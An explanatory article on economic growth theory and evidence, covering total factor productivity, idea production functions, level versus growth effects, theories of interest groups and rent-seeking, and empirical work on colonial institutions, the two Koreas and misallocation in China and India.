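# Institutional Friction, Complexity and the Limits of Economic Growth, with and without AI

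## Growth rates, output levels and kinds of limit

Economic growth is the rise over time in an economy's output. Output is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the finished goods and services an economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation. Dividing GDP by the population gives output per person, a rough measure of average living standards. Economists have long argued about how much laws, officials and vested interests hold back output per person, and more recently about whether artificial intelligence could make it grow much faster than before.

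### The 2 percent record

The United States usually stands in for the world's richest economies because it has been at or near the front for more than a century. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015) puts its output per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. That is nearly a seventeenfold increase, or about 2 percent a year. The rate varied, from 1.76 percent a year between 1870 and 1929 to 2.5 percent between 1950 and 1973 and 1.82 percent between 1973 and 1995. Output per person fell by almost a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak. Recent growth is close to the long-run average. Output per person in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.8 percent higher than a year before, according to *Real gross domestic product per capita*, a series in FRED, the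 data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

Surprisingly, growth stayed on its 2 percent trend as electric power, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 that computing power was about to become 100 million times cheaper would have forecast another half-century of 2 percent growth. These inventions may have done little for the growth rate, or it may have taken all of them to keep growth from fading. The trend alone cannot show which is true.

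Small differences in the rate matter a great deal, because growth compounds: each year's gain comes on top of all the earlier ones.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Multiple after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 2.7 |
| 3% | 23 years | 4.4 |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 10 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | about 2,150 |

The last two rows help in interpreting forecasts. Doubling incomes in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the historical rate. A tenfold rise over the same period requires 16.6 percent a year.

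### Total factor productivity

Output can rise because people work more hours, because they have more equipment, or because the same hours and equipment yield more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, measures the third source. Nobody observes it directly, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divides an index of real output by an index of combined inputs and treats what is left over as TFP. In 2025, output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6 percent and combined inputs grew 1.7 percent, which left TFP growth of 0.8 percent after rounding. The average for 1987 to 2025 was 0.9 percent. Single years are close to useless as evidence of a new trend because TFP growth varies so much. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, TFP rose 3.9 percent in 2021 and fell 1.1 percent in 2022.

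TFP includes everything that the inputs don't explain, not only technology. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) therefore splits it into the stock of ideas multiplied by a term for misallocation, meaning labour or capital stuck where it produces less than it could elsewhere. Jones gives the example of Italy and Spain, where TFP fell for two decades. Neither country lost technical knowledge, so he concludes that misallocation must have grown. Much of the harm from bad rules would show up in the misallocation term.

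(A warning about units. Jones puts US TFP growth since 1950 at about 1.3 percent a year, well above the official 0.9. The periods differ, but he also counts the extra machinery that better technology makes worth buying as part of technology's contribution. If capital earns a third of income, that multiplies the official figure by about 1.5.)

### Why machines alone do not sustain growth

The simplest explanation of growth is that a country saves, builds machines and so produces more. This works for a while and then stops. In the standard model, which goes back to Robert Solow in the 1950s, output is

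Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is about one third. Doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26 percent, because each extra machine has less labour to go with it. Wear and tear, meanwhile, doubles. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, the stock grows only until investment just covers the wear, which happens when K/Y equals s/d.

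If the country raises investment from 20 to 25 percent of its output, capital and output grow faster for some years, until output is about 12 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returns to its earlier rate. US history fits this quite well. The ratio of capital to output has hardly changed, and in Jones's accounts for 1948 to 2013, changes in that ratio contributed 0.1 percentage points of the 2.5 percent annual growth in output per hour, while TFP contributed 2.0 points.

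### Where ideas come from

So sustained growth needs A to keep rising. Ideas are well suited to raising it because any number of people can use the same idea at once, a property that Paul Romer put at the centre of growth theory in 1990. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the spreadsheet program only once.

The idea production function is the equation for how fast new ideas arrive:

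dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ

Here R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. When λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, and when λ is smaller, the rate less than doubles. The exponent φ captures how existing knowledge affects the search. When φ is positive, old discoveries help with new ones, and when it is negative, they make new ones harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ · A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ. The parameter β measures diminishing returns to research, or how quickly proportional improvements get harder to find.

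If β is zero, the model is "fully endogenous", and a fixed number of researchers produces a constant growth rate forever. If β is above zero, the model is "semi-endogenous", and a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain a constant growth rate. If λ and β are both 1, for example, a team of constant size adds the same absolute amount to knowledge every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. To keep the percentage steady, the team has to grow as fast as the stock. In general, technology's long-run growth rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, whatever the size of that effort.

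The evidence favours a positive β. Jones reports, from work with Nicholas Bloom and others, that US research effort rose many times over after the 1930s while TFP growth stayed flat or fell, which implies a β of about 3 for the whole economy if λ is 1. But Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that data of this sort identify only the ratio λ/β. Flat growth despite more researchers could mean that ideas are getting harder to find, or that research hardly speeds up when more people do it at once, in which case β might be close to zero.

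### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect permanently raises or lowers output without changing its long-run growth rate, while a growth effect permanently changes that rate.

Scrapping a rule that kept workers out of a country's most productive cities could have a level effect. If output ends up 25 percent higher once everyone has moved, 20 years later, the reform adds about 1.1 percentage points to annual growth during those years. Then the extra growth stops, and the country stays 25 percent richer than it would have been. A change that permanently raised growth from 2 percent to 3 percent would have a growth effect. After 50 years, output would be about 63 percent higher than on the old path, and the gap would keep widening.

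Level effects and growth effects are very hard to tell apart while they are happening. In this example, the growth effect has raised output by 22 percent after 20 years, and it doesn't overtake the level effect until about year 23. An economist with 20 years of excellent data could easily mistake one for the other.

A long series of level effects can also look like a lasting growth rate. Of the 2 percent annual growth since 1950, Jones attributes 0.5 points to more schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.3 to less misallocation, 0.7 to a rising share of people in research, and only 0.3 to population growth. All of these except population growth have a ceiling, since the time people can spend in school is limited and misallocation cannot fall below zero. If the other sources stopped contributing and nothing replaced them, growth in his model would fall to 0.3 percent a year.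 He calls the exercise back-of-the-envelope, and the misallocation figure in particular is a guess between conflicting studies.

The fading can also be slow. Jones calculates how long growth that starts at 2 percent takes to fall halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 percent. It takes 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and about two centuries if β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips. With β at 0.2, the distinction between a level effect and a growth effect has little practical meaning within a human lifetime.

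Depending on β, the same change can permanently lower either the growth rate or only the level of output. If heavy regulation permanently halves the share of people who do research, technology grows half as fast forever when β is zero and λ is 1. With a positive β, and Jones's assumption that output per person rises with the cube root of research effort, output per person ends up about 21 percent lower than it would have been and then grows at its old rate. Whether bad institutions permanently slow growth therefore depends partly on the idea production function.

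### Exponential and explosive growth

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. At 2 percent, output doubles every 35 years, however rich the country already is. Explosive growth, in the strict sense, is growth whose rate keeps rising. If the first doubling takes 35 years, the second 17.5, the third 8.75 and so on, the total never exceeds 70 years, so the formula reaches infinite output at a definite date. With fixed research effort, the idea production function behaves like this whenever φ is above 1, and at φ = 2 the doubling time halves with each doubling, as in this example. No real economy will produce infinite output, so such a model must fail before that date, and its useful result is the acceleration that comes first.

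Growth can also speed up without ever reaching infinity. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that build robots and get better at it, doubling their numbers in one year and tripling them in the next. Some writers use "explosive" even more loosely, for growth at about ten times today's rate. Steady growth of 20 percent a year would double output about every four years and transform daily life, but it would still be exponential.

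Growth has accelerated before. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States, output per person roughly doubled between the year 1 and 1820. It then grew by an average of 1.24 percent a year up to 1900 and 1.94 percent a year from 1900 to 2006. By comparison, 150 years of steady growth is a short and unusual stretch. This history is weak evidence that growth will accelerate again, but it is a reason not to treat 2 percent as a law of nature. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls a speed-up from automated intelligence "distinctly possible". In some models where machines do all the work, growth explodes in the strict sense.

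### Limits on the rate and limits on the level

A limit on the growth rate caps how fast output can rise. For example, research may consist of experiments that have to be done one after another, so that adding researchers pushes the growth rate towards a ceiling but never past it. Output itself would still have no maximum, and with a ceiling of 5 percent a year, an economy could grow about 130-fold in a century. A limit on the level of output caps how high output can ever go, however quickly or slowly the economy gets there.

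Output can keep growing even when technology has reached a limit. Jones considers a world with a best possible idea, after which there is nothing left to discover. If machines did all the work in that world, they could keep building more machines, and output would grow exponentially until it ran short of something else. In that case, the limit on the level of technology would limit how fast output grows.

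People often dispute a claim about the growth rate of output by citing a limit on its level, or the reverse. The Earth's finite size limits the level, but if that limit is far above today's output, it doesn't rule out several decades of very fast growth first. Slow experiments limit the growth rate, so they could rule out those decades of fast growth even if resources were endless.

### Two questions

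One question is whether rules, bureaucracy and bad incentives lower an economy's long-run growth rate or only its level of output. The other is whether an economy run largely by automated systems would grow ever faster or be held back by complexity, coordination problems, scarce resources, tasks that are hard to automate, or the same institutional friction.

An answer to the first question does not necessarily carry over to the second. If a badly designed tax cuts investment from 25 to 20 percent of output in the country described earlier, the effect depends on whether machines need workers. In today's economy they do, and output ends up about 11 percent lower and then grows at the same rate as before, which is a level effect. If machines could build machines without any workers, capital would no longer run into diminishing returns, and the growth rate would be investment per unit of capital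 minus the share of capital that wears out each year. If a unit of capital makes 0.4 units of output a year and 5 percent of capital wears out, the economy would grow at 5 percent a year before the tax and at 3 percent for as long as the tax lasts. So proof that institutional friction has had only level effects up to now would not show that it will be harmless under automation. Proof that bad institutions slow long-run growth today would not show that they will decide growth under automation either. An automated economy with excellent institutions could still run short of land or energy, and one with poor institutions might accelerate anyway if its machines improved themselves fast enough.

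## How interest groups, rules and incentives can slow an economy

Institutional friction is output or innovation lost because of laws, administrative procedures, vested interests or badly designed incentives. In the main theories, people do what benefits them personally and the economy as a whole loses, even if nobody intends that. The theories differ on how large the loss is and on whether it lowers the growth rate or only the level of output.

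### Why small groups organise and large ones do not

The American economist Mancur Olson began by asking which groups manage to lobby at all. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he pointed out that when a lobby wins a favourable law, everyone in the group benefits, including members who contributed nothing, so each member would prefer to let the others pay. A member who receives a fraction S of the total benefit V will cover the cost C alone only if S × V is greater than C.

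Suppose a tariff is worth $10 million a year to the makers of a product, and lobbying for it costs $500,000. If there are ten equal firms, each gains $1 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for all the lobbying. If there are 10,000 small producers, each gains $1,000, and none of them will pay for the lobbying alone. Customers have even less reason to act. Ten million buyers might lose $12 million between them, but that is $1.20 each, so hardly any of them will write to a legislator about it.

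Large groups sometimes organise, but Olson argued that to do so they need a benefit reserved for members or a penalty for staying out, such as a rule that a factory hires only union members. Consumers and taxpayers usually have no such benefit or penalty.

*The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) extended the argument to how societies change over time. Even groups that can organise do so slowly and with difficulty, but once formed, they rarely disband. Olson concluded that stable societies with unchanged boundaries accumulate more and more of these groups, one of the book's nine implications listed in Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021). He called groups that fight over shares of income "distributional coalitions".

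### The 1 percent example

Suppose a group earns 1 percent of national income, and a new rule transfers $1 million to it from everyone else but also wastes resources, which reduces total output. The group keeps the whole $1 million but bears only 1 percent of the lost output, so it comes out ahead as long as the loss is below $100 million. It may therefore press for the rule even if society loses almost 100 times the amount transferred. A group with half of national income would gain only if the loss were less than twice the transfer. In general, a group with a share s of income gains from any transfer that costs society less than 1/s times its value. Resources' *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed* compares such groups to wrestlers in a china shop, who "destroy more than they carry away".

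The figure of 100 is an upper limit on what the group would tolerate, and most transfers probably cost far less. If a rule costs everyone else $100 million and brings the group $1 million, the others could pay the group $2 million to give it up, and both sides would be better off. But the people who would have to pay are a large, unorganised group, and each of them would rather leave it to the rest, as Olson's first book argues. When the losers are few, they can organise more easily, as car makers can against a tariff on steel. The most wasteful rules should therefore be the ones that spread their costs thinly.

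### From transfers to slow technology

A wasteful transfer lowers output but does not explain slow growth, so Olson also needed a reason why coalitions would delay new methods. One reason is that they decide by bargaining and voting. According to Marginal Revolution, Olson held that coalitions decide more slowly than their member firms and individuals, have crowded agendas, and more often fix prices than quantities. Any large organisation has some of these problems. A new machine may change how many workers a plant needs, which skills it needs and what they are worth. Each change reopens an old bargain, and members whose skills would lose their value have good reason to refuse. Olson concludes that coalitions slow both the adoption of technology and the movement of resources, "thereby reducing the rate of economic growth" (quoted on the blog Thingfinder, 2014).

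Coalitions that slow the adoption of new technology don't always lower a country's growth rate. Suppose advances in the world's technology raise output by 2 percent a year, and coalitions keep a country 20 years behind. Its output is about a third lower than it could be, but it still grows at 2 percent a year, so the delay has a level effect rather than a growth effect. Growth stays lower only if the delay keeps lengthening. If it lengthens by three months every year, the country takes up only nine months' worth of new technology each year and grows at 1.5 percent.

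As Olson's coalitions accumulate, they could keep lengthening the delay, perhaps for many decades. But once every industry has its coalitions and the delay stops lengthening, growth should return to 2 percent, with output on a much lower path. On this reading, Olson's growth effect is a long series of level effects.

### Germany, Japan, Britain and Sweden

Olson's main historical evidence was the contrast between Germany and Japan, which lost the Second World War, and Britain, which was on the winning side. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had broken up many of the old organisations in Germany and Japan, and both economies then grew so quickly that people called them miracles. Britain had gone longer than any other major nation without dictatorship, invasion or revolution. *How Rich Countries Die* (Greenspun, 2009) quotes Olson's observation that Britain had grown more slowly in the twentieth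 century than other large developed democracies. Olson also stressed that British groups were narrow, with many unions often present in a single factory, whereas the new German and Japanese unions were broad. Having many narrow groups means that more of them can block a change. If five unions must all accept a new machine, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the machine is accepted only about a third of the time.

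But Germany and Japan would probably have grown fast even if the war had not broken up their interest groups. In the standard growth model, a country that loses half its capital but keeps its workers loses about 21 percent of its output. Rebuilding over 15 years then adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth with no change in institutions. Both countries could also copy American methods they had not yet adopted. The economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott note that Western Europe as a whole closed much of its income gap with the United States after the war. In *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels* (2004), they also group Japan with South Korea and Taiwan, which doubled their incomes in a decade or less, and explain all three by large improvements in policy and institutions. That is compatible with Olson's argument, since war may have cleared the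 way for better policy, but it is not evidence that breaking up interest groups caused the growth. The United States is also an awkward case for Olson, because it has led the world in income since 1890 with long-stable institutions and many lobbies.

Sweden looks like a direct counter-example because it stayed out of the war, kept its organisations and grew well. According to Econlib, Olson answered that Swedish organisations were "encompassing". Nearly all unionised manual workers belonged to one large labour organisation, and the employers' organisations were also inclusive. By the 1/s rule, such a group bears a large part of any damage it does.

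The reply is reasonable and follows from his own arithmetic, but it makes the theory much harder to test. If a stable country grows slowly, a defender can say its groups were narrow, and if it grows quickly, that they were broad. To avoid this, a researcher has to measure how broad the groups are before looking at growth, and a simple count of organisations is not enough. Supporters can still point to later work, such as Jac Heckelman's review of the literature, written 25 years after the book, which Thingfinder cites as validation. The original postwar comparison covers too few countries, with too many other differences between them, to settle much.

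### Where talented people go

Rent-seeking means spending effort to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. Olson was mainly concerned with the distortions it leaves behind. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, looked at the people it employs. In their model everyone chooses to be a worker, an entrepreneur or a rent-seeker. An entrepreneur of ability A who hires a workforce H earns

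profit = s · A · F(H) − w · H

where s is the technology that everyone shares, F(H) is what the workforce produces, with diminishing returns, and w is the wage. A worker with twice the ability earns twice the wage. An entrepreneur with twice the ability earns more than twice the profit, because output doubles while the wage bill does not, and because it then pays to run a bigger firm. The ablest people therefore avoid ordinary jobs. But rent-seeking also rewards ability in this way. Rent-seekers take a fraction T of all entrepreneurs' profits, through bribes, fees or taxes, and the abler ones with larger staffs get more of it.

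Technology improves because each period's entrepreneurs build on the best work of the last:

s next period = s this period × ability of the best entrepreneur

The effect on growth depends on whether able people can operate on a larger scale in production or in rent-seeking. If production offers the larger scale, the ablest person starts a firm, and technology grows as fast as it would without any rent-seeking. The level of output is still lower, because rent-seekers employ workers who could have produced something and because some less able entrepreneurs have become rent-seekers. If rent-seeking offers the larger scale, the ablest person becomes a tax farmer or a lobbyist, and the growth rate falls.

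As a hypothetical example, suppose the most able person in each 35-year generation would have doubled the level of technology, which is about 2 percent growth a year, but the best person left in business raises it by only 60 percent, or 1.35 percent a year. After three generations, technology is at about half the level it would have reached.

The growth effect depends on the equation for s, which assumes that a person of given talent improves technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. This amounts to setting β, the measure of diminishing returns to research, to zero. If β were positive, the loss of talent would lower the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, and the full effect could take decades to build up.

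The statistical evidence in the same paper is thin. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny used the share of college students studying law as a proxy for rent-seeking and the share studying engineering as a proxy for entrepreneurship. Across 91 countries, after controlling for income in 1960, a 10-percentage-point higher share in engineering was associated with 0.5 points more annual growth between 1970 and 1985. A 10-point higher share in law was associated with 0.3 points less, but that result was not statistically different from zero. Once they added controls for investment, schooling, government consumption, and revolutions and coups, neither subject had a detectable direct effect, and the estimate for engineering became slightly negative.

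Among the 55 countries with larger student populations, and with the same controls, each extra 10 percentage points of students studying law was associated with about 0.8 percentage points less growth. This result was statistically significant, while engineering's positive association with growth fell just short of significance. Their conclusion that lawyers are "indeed bad" for growth is much stronger than this evidence supports. They admit that lawyers do different jobs in different countries and that they don't know what causes the pattern. Fifteen years of data are also too few to distinguish an effect on the growth rate from an effect on the level of income.

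### Why rent-seeking persists and whom it hurts most

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?*, argued that rent-seeking can become more rewarding as more people do it, whereas most activities become less so. A machine-written wiki entry on the paper from progress.org, *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (2026), gives three reasons. Once a legal code exists, each further lawsuit costs little. People who face attack must pay for defence, which creates more work for the same professions. Each rent-seeker is also less likely to be punished when there are many of them. If a prosecutor can handle five corruption cases a year, five corrupt officials will probably all go to jail, but five hundred will each face a 1 percent risk.

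As a result, two identical countries can end up in very different positions. In one, few people seek rents and honest work pays better, while in the other, so many do that income falls to subsistence and productive work pays too little for anyone to switch back. Small improvements in property rights aren't enough to get the second country out of this position, because they don't change how honest work pays compared with rent-seeking. It would need a large reform all at once. By itself, this effect greatly lowers a country's income level but not its long-run growth rate.

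The growth effect comes from the paper's second argument, about officials who sell permission. An established firm already has its permits and import licences, knows whom to call and may have a lobby. A new firm needs all the permits at once, and has no lobby and little cash for bribes. Its project is also long and risky, so officials can wait until it succeeds and then demand a share. Such bribery is in effect a tax on innovation, and it pushes money and people into established lines of business. How long growth would stay lower again depends on β. The paper gives examples, such as Peru and Equatorial Guinea, but does not measure the effect. *Profits and Development*, by Schwab and Werker, uses the paper's argument to question whether high profits are good for development, since firms can spend them on preserving a status quo with little competition.

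### The rules of the game

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, drew on history to reach a similar view of talent. He thought that enterprising people always exist, so economies do not stagnate for lack of them, and that rules and social prestige determine whether they build businesses, conduct lawsuits or lead armies.

In ancient Rome, an ambitious man of honourable rank could make money from land, lending or political office, but he would lose his standing if he went into commerce, so freed slaves did much of it. Cicero, an honest governor by Roman standards, left his province with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times what he thought enough for a year of luxury. In imperial China, the greatest rewards went to the few hundred men who passed the civil service examinations, held every three years under the Sung dynasty. Merchants could grow rich, but the state might confiscate their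 property, so people with money avoided visible investments. In early medieval Europe, the way to get land was to take it by force. Barons developed better castles, armour and cavalry tactics for this purpose, but these improvements in seizing land added nothing to output.

Baumol's theory is attractive because it makes reform look possible, since a government can change how ambition is rewarded more easily than it can create ambitious people. He proposed no equation for growth, so his theory leaves open whether the harm falls on the level of output or its growth rate. Rules that steer talent away from invention could do either, depending on β, while rules that only waste effort lower the level. He also said that his cases were not conclusive and that he relied on other people's histories. The cases are much better evidence for his first claim, that rewards differed greatly between societies,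 than for how much of the difference in prosperity those rewards caused.

Douglass North, an economic historian, gave the most general version of the argument. He defined institutions as the rules of the game in a society, including laws, property rights and customs, and how well people enforce them. Firms, unions and political parties are the players. The rules matter because they determine how much of the benefit they create people can keep. Suppose an invention would cost $1 million to develop and be worth $5 million to society. An inventor who can keep 10 percent of that value will not develop it, but one who can keep 30 percent will. Baumol cites a real example from North and Robert Thomas. John Harrison developed his ship's chronometer in the eighteenth century in pursuit of a large government prize, presumably because patents gave him too little protection to rely on sales.

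North also explained that bad rules last because organisations that grew up under them profit from them and will spend money to keep them. His account fits both kinds of effect. If rules discourage people from adopting known methods, the country ends up poorer than it could be but can still grow as fast as the rest of the world. If they discourage invention across the world's leading economies, technological progress slows, temporarily or permanently.

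### Keeping better methods out

Parente and Prescott argued firmly for a level effect. They assumed that useful knowledge is available to every country, and asked why some countries don't use it. In *Barriers to Technology Adoption and Development* (Parente and Prescott, 1994), firms in some countries must spend more to adopt the same technology, for instance because of rules, bribes or resistance from workers. *Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1997) explains who creates this obstacle. In its model, a coalition in each industry supplies an input, such as skilled labour, and has the sole right to supply every firm that uses a particular production process. The coalition uses that right to keep an inferior technology in place and to make firms use it inefficiently.

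In Prescott and Parente's model, removing monopoly rights that block better production methods could raise output roughly threefold without any more labour or capital. The size of the gain depends on how much better the blocked methods are. Earlier studies of monopoly had found losses of a few percent of output at most, but they mostly counted the sales lost when a monopolist charges too much. Prescott and Parente also counted the much larger loss from inefficient production.

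In *The Problem of Economic Development*, Parente argues that policy differences are better understood as affecting a country's income level than its growth rate. The strongest evidence for this is that some countries stay behind without falling further behind. According to Parente and Prescott, Latin American income per person has been about 25 percent of the leading country's for a century. If bad institutions had cut the region's growth from 2 percent to 1 percent a year, that figure would have fallen to about 9 percent.

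Africa lost ground between 1960 and 2000. In Parente and Prescott's 2004 theory, this happens because an economy switches from traditional farming to modern production only when modern methods become efficient enough there to be worthwhile, and more restrictions delay that point. For example, if modern know-how improves by 0.5 percent a year, a country that uses it a third as efficiently as the leader switches about 220 years later. During that delay, its restrictions would seem to lower its growth rate. Once it switches, the gap stops widening, and the country can catch up very fast if it then removes the restrictions.

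They propose foreign trade as a remedy. A coalition can force local firms to use an old method only while customers can't buy elsewhere. Postrel quotes Parente's remark that trade is "great for getting rid of these vested interests" in *The Wealth of Nations Depends on How Open They Are*, and Olson drew the same lesson from his own theory.

### When rules and capable states raise growth

Much of the same evidence suggests that some rules, and governments strong enough to enforce them, help economies grow. In Baumol's history, enterprise in medieval Europe began to pay when towns gained legal protection against arbitrary taxation and confiscation, and when serfs who had lived there for a year and a day became free. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) list clear property rights and patents among the things that draw talent into business. The rent-seeking trap in their 1993 paper arises where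 property is insecure, so countries caught in it need better courts and police.

Olson came to a similar view in his later work, where he compared a roving bandit with a stationary one. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on. A stationary bandit is a ruler who expects to stay. If he takes a third of all income in tax, he loses a third of any output he destroys and gains a third of any output he adds, so he will pay for a road if it raises national income by more than three times its cost. This is the 1/s rule again, but here it gives the ruler a reason to build. He also needs state capacity, the ability to collect taxes, enforce laws and carry out policies.

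Stability deserves more credit than *The Rise and Decline of Nations* might suggest. In the regressions of Murphy and colleagues, countries with more revolutions and coups grew significantly more slowly, in both the full and the smaller sample. Upheaval seems to have done more harm than good in most places, although it may have cleared away cartels in Germany and Japan. Countries with higher government spending, excluding defence and education, also grew more slowly. This gives some support to critics of big government, although the result was not significant in the smaller sample.

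A capable state can also enforce bad rules effectively. Baumol describes two medieval dam operators who used working courts for rent-seeking. They sued each other from the thirteenth century to the fifteenth, until one ran out of money for court fees.

For these reasons, counting laws or pages of regulation is a poor way to measure friction, which makes it harder to estimate the cost of regulation statistically. England's Monopolies Act of 1624 added a law but abolished many grants of monopoly. Even a single privilege can be hard to classify from its text. Cistercian monks spread water mills across medieval Europe, and after building one they sometimes went to court to stop the neighbours from using mills driven by animals. A ruling in their favour worked like a patent if the monks would not have built the mill without that protection, but it was a barrier to competition if they would have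 built it anyway.

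## What the data say about the cost of institutional friction

A count of laws mixes helpful rules with harmful ones, so economists measuring friction usually look for cases where institutions differ but little else does. Institutions vary most between countries, but countries also differ in many other ways. Comparing plants, cities or firms of nearly the same size isolates the effect of institutions better, though each comparison covers only a small part of the friction in an economy.

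### Former colonies

Rich countries tend to have less corruption and better courts than poor ones. Johnson (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, compared income per person in 2023 with a score of up to 6 for corruption, law and order, and the quality of the bureaucracy. One extra point goes with roughly twice the income. But this correlation is weak evidence that better institutions make countries richer. Rich countries can afford better courts, a third factor such as education might improve both institutions and income, and experts may give a country's institutions higher scores because they know it is rich.

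In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to isolate the effect of institutions on income. They needed something that shaped institutions long ago and has no other influence on income now, and they chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies. Where Europeans could survive, as in New Zealand, they settled in large numbers and demanded property rights and limits on government. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, as in much of West Africa, colonial powers were more likely to set up states mainly to extract resources. The paper argues that both kinds of institution outlasted independence.

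The calculation first uses only the old death rates to predict how well each country protected investors from expropriation between 1985 and 1995, on a scale from 0 to 10. It then compares the predicted scores with income in 1995. Income in 1995 cannot have changed death rates in 1800, so the result cannot come from higher income leading to better institutions. Across 64 former colonies, one extra point raised the logarithm of income per person by 0.94 (standard error 0.16), which multiplies income by about 2.6. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income up to sevenfold. Chile was in fact more than eleven times as rich as Nigeria. In their 2000 working paper, they attributed about three quarters of the income gaps among former colonies to institutions.

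The estimate is valid only if colonial settler death rates affected modern income through institutions alone. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the diseases that killed Europeans did far less harm to local adults, who had built up immunity. Each year 11 of every 1,000 local soldiers died in Bengal and 13 in Madras, compared with between 70 and 170 of every 1,000 British soldiers. But other routes are possible. Assenova and Regele (2017), in *Revisiting the effect of colonial institutions on comparative economic development*, found that settler deaths rose with temperature and that output fell with it, so the death rates might partly stand in for climate. Acemoglu and colleagues had controlled for climate and latitude, however, and their estimate hardly moved. The schooling and skills that settlers brought with them are another possible route, as Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2004.

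The most damaging criticism concerns the death rates. In his comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Albouy (2012) pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries were assigned another country's rate, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. He also objected that the data mixed the rates of labourers, bishops and soldiers, many of them on campaign, in a way that favoured the hypothesis. His corrections weakened the link between deaths and institutions so much that the second-stage estimates became unreliable.

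Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, had already answered Albouy's drafts. They agreed that some of the highest death rates were suspect, so they capped all rates at 250 per 1,000, a ceiling taken from a nineteenth-century authority on military deaths. This strengthened their result. They also objected that Albouy dropped almost 60 percent of the sample, leaving 28 countries, and that one of those, Gambia, largely drove his findings. The original relationship returned even in the small sample when they applied the cap or excluded Gambia.

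The direction of the result probably survives this dispute, but if one small country can change the estimate this much, 0.94 is less precise than its narrow margin of error suggests. The question was still open enough that Buchner, Rose and colleagues surveyed experts on it in *Seeking Scientific Consensus* (2025), more than a decade after the published exchange.

Even if the estimate is right, it concerns the level of income in one year. Johnson notes that the gaps in average prosperity between countries have hardly changed for over a century. As with Latin America, a stable gap suggests an effect on the level of income, because an effect on growth would have kept widening the gap.

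### The two Koreas

North and South Korea were one country until 1945, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between colonies. They had similar incomes when Japanese occupation ended that year, and both were badly damaged in the 1950s. According to Johnson, South Korean income per person is now about 45 times its 1946 level, or roughly 5 percent growth a year. It rose from under 10 percent of the American level in 1960 to over 70 percent. North Korean income has not risen in decades, as far as anyone can tell. North Korea's official figures are untrustworthy, but satellite photographs taken at night show that it is mostly dark while South Korea is brightly lit.

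The divergence between North and South Korea is the best evidence that institutions can matter enormously, and no other explanation seems to come close. It is much less useful for deciding which institutions matter, because the North differs from the South in central planning, dictatorship, isolation from trade and military spending all at once. South Korea's rapid growth began under authoritarian governments in the 1960s, whereas Johnson dates its strong democracy from the 1980s. The comparison is also of little use for estimating the marginal cost of an American zoning board.

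South Korea's 5 percent growth was mostly catch-up and should fade as the country approaches the leaders. It was therefore a huge level effect, spread over more than 60 years. North Korea has kept falling further behind. Bad enough institutions can evidently hold growth near zero for as long as they last, even while technology improves elsewhere. Latin America's gap, by contrast, has been stable.

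### Plants that are the wrong size

A country can have good plants and good workers and still combine them badly. Suppose an industry has 100 workers and two plants. One produces 2 times the square root of its workforce, and the other produces 1 times the square root. Output is highest, at about 22 units, when 80 workers are in the better plant. If a licensing rule or a banker's favoritism puts 80 workers in the worse plant instead, output is about 18 units, or 20 percent less.

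Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, used plant records to estimate the productivity lost to misallocation. In their model, plants in an efficient industry all earn the same revenue per unit of input, since a plant that earned more would expand until its prices fell. A wide spread in this revenue suggests that something, perhaps a tax, a permit or a refused loan, keeps productive plants small or unproductive ones in business. The spread was wider in both countries than in the United States. Narrowing it to the American level would have raised manufacturing TFP by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India.

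According to Klenow (2022), TFP in American manufacturing was 2.3 times China's in 1998. Misallocation alone would make it 1.5 times as high, which is about half of the total gap on a log scale. For India in 1994, misallocation accounted for about a third of the gap. Klenow also reports that revenue per unit of input is highest in the most technically efficient plants, especially in developing economies. This is consistent with friction holding back the best firms most.

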